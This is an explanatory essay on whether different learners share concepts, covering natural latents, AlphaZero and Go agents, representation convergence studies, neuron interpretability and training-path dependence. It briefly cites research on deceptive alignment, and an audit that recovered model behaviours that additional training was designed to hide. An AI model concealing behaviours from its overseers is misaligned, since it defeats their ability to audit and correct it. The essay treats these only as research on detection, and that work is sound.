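Mediation means the parts are independent once we know Λ. Redundancy means each part is enough to recover Λ. *H* is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after we have seen one part, and ε is a small tolerance, which is zero in the exact case.

Suppose two postcards arrive from the same town on the same day. Each mentions whether it was sunny or rainy there and has a randomly chosen red or blue stamp.

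| Candidate latent | Are the cards independent once we know it? | Does each card reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weather | Yes | Yes |
| The first card's stamp | No, both still depend on the weather | No |
| The weather and the first card's stamp | Yes | No, the second card doesn't show the first stamp |

Only the weather meets both conditions. The last candidate also makes the cards independent, but it contains the weather plus a detail that the cards don't share.

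Wentworth and Lorell prove the general result that any latent meeting the mediation condition determines every latent meeting the redundancy condition. Information that appears in both parts has to come from whatever connects them, and a mediating latent contains everything that connects them.

The theorem also applies when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely beforehand. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The majority side is almost redundant, because either batch usually reveals it, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits.

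With batches of 100 flips, the 0.058 bits would rise to about 0.18. Each part therefore has to be large enough to reveal the latent. For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate parts.

### When one mind's concepts must appear in another

Two models can make identical predictions while using different internal quantities, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. They assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each has a latent fully explaining how the two parts are related.

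Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, Bob's latent must determine it because his latent mediates. Naturalness is necessary because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. Either choice makes the parts independent, so his latent is guaranteed to determine hers only if she could recover hers from each part alone.

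This result allows for both shared and new concepts. Bob may know about the weather and the first stamp while Alice knows only about the weather. His concepts then include hers and one that she lacks. Similarly, a chess program could have every natural concept that grandmasters have, along with others of its own.

However, the assumption about predictions is a serious limit, because the theorem can apply only where two agents' predictions agree. AlphaZero and a grandmaster agree that a player who loses a queen for nothing will probably lose the game, but they disagree about many subtler positions. The theorem is therefore most useful for explaining familiar shared concepts. It offers no guarantee about a machine-only concept that makes the machine's predictions differ from ours.

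The theorem also doesn't show that real learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything the parts share. A learner with limited capacity would benefit from storing it without the extra details. This argument is reasonable, but they present it only as an intuition.

### Objections that Wentworth accepts, and one he doesn't

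Wentworth has accepted several objections to the theory, including that it addresses what information a model contains but not the form that information takes. An encrypted message contains everything in the original but is useless to a reader without the key. Similarly, AlphaZero's activations could fully determine a concept that no practical probe could read. The guarantee about Alice and Bob doesn't solve this problem, because it establishes that a translation exists but not that anyone could find it.

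His earlier theorems also described the information about a system that remains at an infinite distance, but useful concepts apply at limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to the machine, even if it doesn't matter in another galaxy. *Natural Latents* partly addresses this objection because its theorems need only two parts and tolerate small errors.

Wentworth also concedes that he once overstated how far the mathematics shows that good summaries must be short. When critics complained that few experiments had tested the hypothesis, he replied that he had run some simple checks on small image networks. He added that he was trying to find the right theory quickly before building a defensible case for it. That may be a sensible way to do research, but it means outsiders have had little direct evidence to judge.

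Wentworth and his critics disagree about how to divide a system into parts. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of its midpoint. Each particle's position shows which side they are on, so that information is redundant. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance does not show which side they are on, so the redundancy disappears even though the particles are the same. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which gives the world a preferred division into small regions. The critics doubt that this is enough, because physicists find centres of mass natural too.

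### How should we divide up a game?

The reply about locality doesn't help much with chess, where a bishop in one corner can attack a piece in the opposite one. We could instead treat two moments of the same game as the parts. *Natural Latents* includes a similar example, in which some features of a system last while the rest get scrambled. During a quiet stretch of a chess game, the number of pieces stays the same, so it can be read from either moment. But the two moments also share much else, such as where most of the pieces stand, so knowing the number of pieces would not make them independent.

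Go poses a different difficulty. People and AlphaGo Zero both learned to judge ladders, but the outcome of a ladder is not redundant information. If the parts are two corners of the board, neither may be enough to tell whether a ladder works, because a single stone far from where the ladder starts can change the result.

We could also take two large batches of games as the parts, like Carol's batches of coin flips. The rule for ladders is then redundant, because a learner could work it out from either batch. But so is everything else that stays the same from game to game. The natural latent would be all these regularities together, and the theorem doesn't divide them into concepts.

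Suppose one learner records material (*m*) and king safety (*k*), while another records *m* + *k* and *m* − *k*. Each can calculate the other's numbers, so their latents are equivalent under the theorem. Most chess players would say that only the first learner shares their concepts. Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are discrete is supposed to rule out such mixtures, but the theorem does not establish that claim.

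### Do concepts depend on the observer's aims?

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners converge mainly because they are already alike, and that they need similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals to do so. To show that goals matter, it describes a game in which a program can change the colours of a grid of 36 black or white squares. A program that scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half benefits from distinguishing top from bottom, while one that scores points for a white rim and a black centre benefits from distinguishing rim from centre. A program with plenty of memory needs neither distinction, since it can store the right action for every square.

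Wentworth replies below the essay that learners need similar surroundings, but not similar goals or limits. If capable learners with different goals failed to converge, he would count that among the clearest refutations of his hypothesis. He adds that for this, the goals must reward general abilities and the learners must acquire them. A weaker or narrower learner may use only some of the natural abstractions. Different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew.

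The coloured grid is probably too simple to reward general abilities, so it doesn't refute this version of the hypothesis. But the reply makes the hypothesis harder to test on game agents. AlphaZero is extremely good at chess and can't do anything else, so if it lacks a human concept, Wentworth could attribute that to its narrowness.

Another reader of the essay points out that if both programs played on the same grid, each would have to predict the other and would therefore learn the other's distinction. AlphaZero never has to predict a different kind of player, because it plays only against itself. A human player may have a good sense of which positions people find hard to defend when short of time. AlphaZero has no reason to learn this, even if the concept is natural for anyone who plays against people.

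### Do vision and language networks converge?

The largest body of evidence about convergence comes from networks that process pictures and text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Evidence of convergence would support both this hypothesis and Wentworth's, although his is about separate concepts rather than whole representations.

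Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision network's representation, then the ten other captions closest to its caption in a language model's representation. The score is the share of the ten pictures whose captions are also on the second list, so three matches out of ten give 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Better language models tended to match vision networks more closely, although they had learned only from text.

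*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes two possible reasons why representations converge. Training may favour simple representations, or fewer representations may work for many tasks than for one. The need to handle many tasks can't explain much about AlphaZero, which learns one game at a time.

Several studies in 2026 questioned how much the networks share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Wider layers produce more chance similarity, and picking the best match among many layers makes a high score by luck more likely. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by randomly shuffling which caption went with which picture, and adjusted the scores for them.

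After the adjustment, the trend largely disappeared for measures that compare all the similarities between items at once. For one such measure, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for a measure of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024. The score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs in which both networks processed pictures, or both processed text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With so many items, sensible neighbours can differ. The closest picture to a photograph of a car may show another car from the same angle, while the closest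 caption may describe the same model of car. The score stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newest models, higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer came with a closer match to the vision network. The trend toward a closer match partly continued when ability was measured with two older language tests.

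*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that convergence is only local. It connects all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links and finds that better networks have more of these links in common. The lengths of the links agree much less. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the finding of local convergence.

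Shi and colleagues argue that these studies conflict largely because they use different standards for agreement. Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024. They also found that adjusting for the choice of the best layer can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers, the overall arrangement still became more similar as language models grew. So networks clearly share broad categories, but image and text networks probably differ in much of the fine detail, and networks may or may not be converging overall.

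Some of the agreement also doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained network still preserves some of the similarities in its input, so a high score before training isn't very surprising. A high score after training is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless researchers compare it with the score for untrained models.

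### Converging on the world or on human data?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. *Reality and Practice* accepts that the networks converge, but argues that the mathematics points only to statistics of the data, such as which things tend to appear together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that networks share a common structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation.

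The training data matters for natural abstractions because people produced it, choosing what to photograph and which features to mention in a caption. A vision network and a language model could both pick up human categories from those choices, even if a learner without human data would divide the world differently.

AlphaZero is a cleaner test in this respect because, although people invented chess, it learned to play without human games or ideas about how to play. However, evidence from networks that choose actions is scarcer. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored whether the hypothesis holds for networks that predict the effects of actions, which is closer to what game agents learn.

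### Shared, new and missing concepts in games

AlphaZero's use of material and king safety supports the claim that different learners find the same summaries. It learned these concepts without a teacher and on hardware very different from a human brain. But it had the same rules and goal as human players, so even *Abstractions are not Natural* might predict some convergence. The result shows that people and machines can share concepts even when they learn very differently, but it doesn't show that learners with different goals would share them.

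Machine-only concepts are compatible with the hypothesis if people hadn't reached them yet. Chess players have explored only a small part of the game, so we shouldn't expect them to have found all its natural abstractions. If that is right, people should be able to learn the new concepts once they see enough examples. The small, uncontrolled study of grandmasters is slight evidence that they can. The change in professional Go after 2016 is probably better evidence, because it involved many more players and several years of practice.

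Concepts that only humans have are harder to explain this way. People judge Go groups that form loops by a rule that is short, useful and always correct. It seems that a strong learner should find such a rule, yet superhuman programs misjudge these groups. Loops rarely appear in self-play, so Wentworth could reply that the programs learn in a different environment from ours. But programs that had trained on loops still lost to new variations. A learner with a strong bias toward the general rule should have found it by then. This is evidence against the idea that every sufficiently strong player ends up with the same concepts, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the networks may need more examples or a better design.

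Differences between training runs are weaker evidence. AlphaZero's runs ended up with different preferred replies to the Ruy Lopez, but a preference between two equally good moves isn't a summary of anything. Researchers also found the same main concepts in the two runs they probed. Even if each run had also developed concepts for its own opening, Wentworth could say that each had learned a different subset of the natural concepts.

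### Does the hypothesis predict a learning order?

The definition of a natural latent doesn't refer to time or difficulty, so the hypothesis doesn't predict which concept an agent should learn first without a theory of learning. Even networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, can learn different representations in different orders, as small networks did when researchers trained them to combine the elements of mathematical groups.

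A reasonable guess is that learners pick up highly redundant information early. The number of pieces is visible in every position and affects nearly every result, so an agent gets many chances to learn from it. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, deep networks also learn patterns earlier when those patterns account for more of the data. The guess would explain why AlphaZero used material early and AlphaGo Zero grasped ladders late. But it was made after the evidence was known, so a proper test would have to measure redundancy in advance.

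If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, the learning order would tell us nothing about whether an agent ends up with the natural concepts. Every capable learner would acquire them whatever it learned first. In the earlier notation, with *F* standing for having those concepts and *O* for a human-like order,

*P*(*F* | *O*) = *P*(*F* | not *O*) = 1

So the strongest version guarantees the shared concepts, but it also makes the human-like order irrelevant as evidence for them. The order can be informative only if learners sometimes fail to converge or stop training before they do.

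### A concept that no person could learn

Chess or Go could in principle provide evidence against Wentworth's claim that general learners can pick up any natural abstraction. Such evidence would be a concept that clearly helped a machine win but that the best players still couldn't use after years of coaching. The claim could still be true, though, because the concept might be too large for a human brain, which the hypothesis allows for, or it might be a peculiarity of one program rather than a natural abstraction.

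Researchers could check both possibilities by looking for the concept in strong agents with different designs and by finding the smallest network that can learn it.

| Do other strong agents have the concept? | Can a very small network learn it? | What people's failure to learn it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | General learners can't pick up every natural abstraction |
| Yes | No | The concept may be natural but too large for a human brain |
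| No | Yes or no | The concept may be a peculiarity of one agent |

The first row would damage the hypothesis most, but defenders could still argue about what counts as too large, because a small network and a brain have different strengths. The last row would also be a problem for it if the concept were very useful, because other capable agents should then have found it.

Nobody has run this test. A grandmaster failed to learn a concept from AlphaZero, but this is far from a counterexample because the grandmaster had one short lesson rather than years of coaching. The study's method would be a good starting point. Researchers could take the concepts that grandmasters found hardest, check whether other chess engines have them, and give a larger group of strong players months to learn them.

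## Does a human-like training path make an agent easier to interpret or predict?

A human-like training path probably makes an agent only slightly easier to interpret or predict. It gives researchers a list of familiar concepts to look for, but it doesn't make the rest of the network readable. An early checkpoint is a good guide to later behaviour only if later training builds on what the network learned first. Even when the finished agent is strange, comparing checkpoints can help show when a change happened.

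Developers may hope to interpret the finished network in human terms, predict what the agent will do in new situations, or learn something from its training history. They can achieve any one of these without the others. For example, an agent that uses only familiar concepts could still surprise us by how it weighs them, and an agent's behavior could be predictable even if nobody can explain it by examining the network.

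### Clear concepts and familiar ones

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder to understand beyond it. This account comes from Evan Hubinger's interpretation of Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019).

According to this conjecture, very simple models are easy to interpret. A linear regression, for example, has just one coefficient per input. Somewhat stronger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. At around human level, he expected networks to start using concepts that are "still crisp but now quite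 alien".

Olah compared networks of different ability, not checkpoints of one network. If the same pattern held during training, an agent would be easiest to interpret at about human strength, and a developer who studied it then would overestimate how easy the finished version would be to interpret. Hubinger thinks the decline in interpretability beyond human strength may only reflect the limits of human readers, and that people with help from AI systems might not see it.

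In the conjecture, clarity and familiarity are separate properties. A network is clear if each of its parts does one well-defined job, and familiar if people already have a concept for that job. Most of the evidence since 2019 concerns clarity.

Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that networks are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Many neurons had seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

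Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has several for different kinds of car.

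This supports Olah's view that capable networks can have clear concepts, but it undermines his explanation for the unclear ones. In Cammarata's networks, a lack of capacity made concepts coarser but not more confused. AlexNet may therefore be harder to interpret than InceptionV1 because of its design rather than its lower capability.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that neurons in language models can be described concisely.

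*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is clear, but no single human concept covers the situations in which it fires.

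Other researchers are less convinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Even if every neuron in a large language model had a simple description, nobody could follow all the neurons the model needs for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need per token if their prediction error may rise by only 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000.

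### Do these findings carry over to self-taught agents?

All these networks learned from human text or from photographs that people had labelled. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the Titanic, which is easy to describe because people have written so much about the ship. Findings about clarity might carry over to AlphaZero, since they concern how networks divide up their work, but findings about familiarity probably don't, because AlphaZero learned from its own games. One of its neurons could respond to a single recurring arrangement of pieces that chess players have no word for. A study that relies on short descriptions might count that neuron as not understood, even though it is clear.

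Researchers could separate clarity from familiarity by asking people to predict when a neuron will be active instead of naming the idea it represents. They could show strong players some positions in which the neuron is active, then ask whether it will be active in others. If players predicted well but could not name the idea, the neuron would be clear but unfamiliar. Running this test at several checkpoints would show whether AlphaZero became less clear, less familiar or both as it passed human strength. The existing evidence is mixed. Most activation patterns in AlphaZero's later layers remain unexplained, but grandmasters could usually see the point of its moves afterwards.

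An early human-like phase could make the finished network seem easier to interpret than it is. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers once hoped to understand image classifiers through neurons that respond to only one category. Later experiments showed that these neurons harmed the networks' performance, and further work traced them to early training. If something similar happened in a game agent, the easiest concepts to find could be ones the agent learned early and no longer needs.

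### Explaining the move instead of the network

Developers who can't read a network may still be able to explain its choices. Press and Golubev have language models explain why a chess engine ranks one move above another, and score each explanation by whether it holds in positions the language model hasn't seen. An explanation consists of motifs, short programs that return True or False for a position, such as one that checks whether the player to move is ahead in material.

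They took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and a weaker one loses it. The engine Stockfish 18 then played on from both moves to produce three sets of later positions. Positives follow the best move and keep the advantage, negatives follow the weaker move, and "nearby negatives" start with the best move but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. Nearby negatives therefore often look much like the positives.

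The language model gets four positives and four negatives and proposes motifs that should be True for the positives only. Press and Golubev test each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight new nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so one that is right for all eight positives, six negatives and two nearby negatives would score 25%.

When asked directly, the models often picked out accidental details. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 proposed a motif that is True when White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This fitted the examples but was also True for every nearby negative, so it scored zero.

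BinProp, Press and Golubev's method, first has the model build a collection of general motifs. In each of 100 rounds, the model proposes a motif, and the program tests it on 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, the motif "being ahead in material" is present in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one point, unless they overlap too much with a better one. To explain a particular move, it picks motifs that have a large gap and fit the eight examples, and the model puts them into words.

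The method raised the scores of all eight language models in chess, and of all eight in Go. These are the average scores of the four that did best in Go:

| Model | Chess, asked directly | Chess, BinProp | Go, asked directly | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

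Fable 5's rise from 3.1% to 29.6% is large, but a program that answered True or False at random for each position would average about 35%. Real motifs can score lower than that because a motif that is True for a positive is often also True for the nearby negatives, which brings its score to zero. The scores are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how good an explanation is.

Fifteen titled players also compared the explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is consistent with no preference. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure was 74.6%, but that interval also includes 50%. Part of that increase is expected even if players judge independently. If two players each had a 60% chance of preferring BinProp's explanation, both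 would choose it in 36% of cases and both would reject it in 16%, so it would win 69% of the cases in which they agreed.

Press and Golubev say their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp doesn't use the engine's activations, so if AlphaZero and Stockfish preferred the same move to the same alternative, it would give the same explanation for both choices, even if the engines had reached them by completely different calculations. The method can help a player see why a move is good, but a developer can't use it to find out which concepts the engine uses.

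They also tested an earlier method that does start from a network. It probes Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, for 21 human concepts, and a language model then writes a commentary based on the five most relevant. With Fable 5 as the language model, the explanations scored only 5.1%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the commentary had to be translated into programs before scoring. Still, knowing which familiar concepts a network represents may not be enough to explain why one move is better than another.

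### Does the route matter?

A developer can observe an agent at many checkpoints, but those observations help predict its behaviour in new situations only if what the developer sees will last. Hubinger discussed this problem in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by contrasting two possible worlds, one with high path dependence and one with low. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training.

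The best argument for monitoring an agent's training path is that early solutions tend to persist. Once a network has learned a feature that solves a problem, training puts little pressure on it to learn another that solves the same problem, so the feature it learns first can shape how it handles unfamiliar cases. If early features persist, a check halfway through training would still be valid at the end, even if the agent became much stronger.

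Agents that learn from their own behaviour may be especially path-dependent, because their early habits determine which situations they meet, and those situations then reinforce the habits. This is how different AlphaZero runs could settle on different replies to the Ruy Lopez. One reader of the post expects learning from one's own behaviour to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety.

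The strongest argument that the training path matters little is that the task and the network's design leave little room for variation. Whatever clumsy solutions an agent learns first, training may replace them with better ones. Language models of many sizes, for example, develop the same mechanism for continuing repeated text at around the same point in training. If outcomes are this consistent, a developer would learn more about an agent from a finished one trained in the same way than from an early checkpoint of the agent itself.

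Part of the disagreement is about what counts as path dependence. One reader describes a small network that trained with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then without it. It classified some inputs differently from a network that had never had the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 more steps. A sceptic replied that a deliberate intervention may well have lasting effects, but that the training path hardly matters if nearly all ordinary runs lead to the same result. Both could be right. A developer who only wants to predict the outcome needs to know how ordinary runs end, while one who wants to change it needs to know whether an intervention's effects would last.

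The post also asks how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and how well one run predicts another. The answers could vary independently:

| Do an agent's traits last from mid-training to the end? | Do separate runs end up alike? | Best source for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The agent's own checkpoints |
| No | Yes | Finished agents from other runs |
| Yes | Yes | Either |
| No | No | The finished agent itself |

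### A mouse that first learns to find the corner

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, show that an early checkpoint can be misleading. They trained an agent to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on a small grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but could otherwise be anywhere. In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random. It then learned to head for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was.

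An observer who stopped watching at the corner stage would have predicted the wrong behaviour for most positions of the cheese. With some settings, only some runs passed through this stage, but the runs that skipped it also learned to go straight to the cheese. In this task, the final behaviour depended little on the training path if training lasted long enough.

How predictable an agent was depended much more on its training situations than on whether its training path was human-like. If an agent is trained to reach cheese in a maze and the cheese is always in the corner, it learns to go to the corner and continues to do so when the cheese is elsewhere. Heading for the corner and heading for the cheese look the same during training, so a developer has to move the cheese to find out which the agent has learned at any checkpoint.

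Language models show more path dependence, at least in the details. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) studied a few activations that grow far larger than the others. Their positions in the network depend on the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. In one small model, the largest activation moved between three positions before settling in one after about 5,000 training updates. Researchers can predict its final position from a checkpoint saved after that point, but not from another run.

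Biderman and colleagues found that partly trained checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models for predicting what a language model would memorise, although neither was accurate enough to forecast which passages. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews studies that trained language models repeatedly with different seeds. The runs developed in broadly similar ways, but a few were outliers, and finished models could retain traces of their seed.

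The answer probably depends on the trait. In AlphaZero, the main concepts looked alike in the two runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, so a finished agent from another run would be good for predicting them. Its preferred openings varied between runs but formed early and lasted, so the agent's own checkpoints would be better for predicting those. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have no agreed test for separating the possible sources of path dependence.

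A human-like training path helps us predict an agent's behavior mainly when its early traits last. If AlphaZero's early grasp of material survives, we can expect it to avoid losing a queen for nothing in positions it has never seen. But we can't infer much from the path about how later concepts will change how much it values material. Those concepts matter most in positions where people would find a forecast useful, such as when giving up the queen is the best move.

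### Using checkpoints to date a change

Checkpoints can be informative even if the finished agent doesn't resemble its early versions. Once researchers know that a concept appeared between two checkpoints, they can compare those two networks to see which parts changed, then alter those parts to check whether they matter. Agents can lose abilities and regain them, so it is safer to test every checkpoint when looking for a concept. With 100 checkpoints, halving the range each time would take only seven tests, but this assumes that the concept never disappears once learned.

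An even better check is to change when a representation forms. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which language models suddenly developed an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammatical ability jumped. By changing that timing, the researchers confirmed that the representation led to the jump.

A neuron's training history can also explain behaviour that looks arbitrary in the trained model. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions, but the checkpoints show how one developed from the other.

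Comparing versions of a model can also reveal hidden changes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a language model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the training was designed to hide. The additional training mostly reused what neurons already did, which may be why the earlier version was useful for comparison.

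### Detecting stages without naming them

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training. It is one of six approaches in Barez and colleagues' survey. Much of this work uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Its main measure is the local learning coefficient, λ, which researchers use to measure complexity. λ is low if many nearby parameter settings work about as well as the current one.

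Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. For an idealised learner that has seen *n* episodes, each candidate policy has a cost of roughly

*F* = *nG* + λ log *n*

*G* is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The learner favours the policy with the lowest cost. In an invented example, a simple policy has a regret of 0.1 and a λ of 30, while a complex one has no regret and a λ of 130. After 1,000 episodes, their costs are about 307 and 898, so the learner favours the simple policy. After 20,000, they are about 2,297 and 1,287, so it favours the complex one. The switch comes at around 9,100 episodes.

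The theory therefore predicts that regret will fall in steps while complexity rises in steps. The mouse agent fitted this prediction. Over 25 runs, its estimated λ averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the corner stage and 329 once it went straight to the cheese. In the final stage, λ slowly fell although the behaviour hardly changed. The network was still changing internally, so a probe fitted at the start of that stage might have stopped working by the end.

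Real training differs from the idealised process in the formula, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two is unknown. The grid also has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate regret exactly, which nobody can do for chess.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same theory to predict that a training example's influence on the network peaks at the transitions between stages. If this holds for self-play, developers who found a transition could look for the games that caused it.

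In larger networks, such measures may be better at tracking slow development than at showing when it happens. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compared an estimate from singular learning theory with the accuracy of a probe for each of 144 components of a network, over about 140 checkpoints. The typical correlation between the two was 0.71 over all of training, but only 0.05 for changes from one checkpoint to the next. Noise has more effect on small changes, but at this resolution the estimate was almost no help in predicting when the probe would improve.

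### When the new concept has no name

A measure like λ doesn't need a list of concepts, so it could detect a concept that only machines have. But it would show only that the network had become more complex, not what the network had learned. In the grid world, Elliott and colleagues could draw the agent's policy as a map of arrows and see that the agent was heading for the corner. They then defined the stages themselves and used a program to detect them. Chess has far too many positions to map a policy this way.

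The change may also be too small to notice. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which a smooth overall learning curve hid sudden improvements in particular skills until the researchers separated the examples by type. Suppose a new concept matters in one position out of 1,000 and reduces the error there from 0.8 to 0.2. The average error falls by only 0.0006. Sorting the positions by type would reveal the improvement, but researchers would first have to know which type to look for.

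A human-like training path can make researchers more likely to miss an agent's unfamiliar concepts. If king safety becomes readable in a chess agent when researchers expect it to, they can attribute any improvement at that time to king safety, and may not look for an unfamiliar concept that developed alongside it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting positions by how much the agent's choices changed between two checkpoints, without first naming what to look for. The search for AlphaZero's new concepts began in a similar way, with positions on which two late versions disagreed. Strong players could then study the positions where choices changed most, or a method like BinProp could look for motifs that distinguish those positions from the rest. But those motifs would be proposed by language models, which learned about chess largely from people. If the models found nothing, developers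 still wouldn't know whether the change was unimportant or just unfamiliar.
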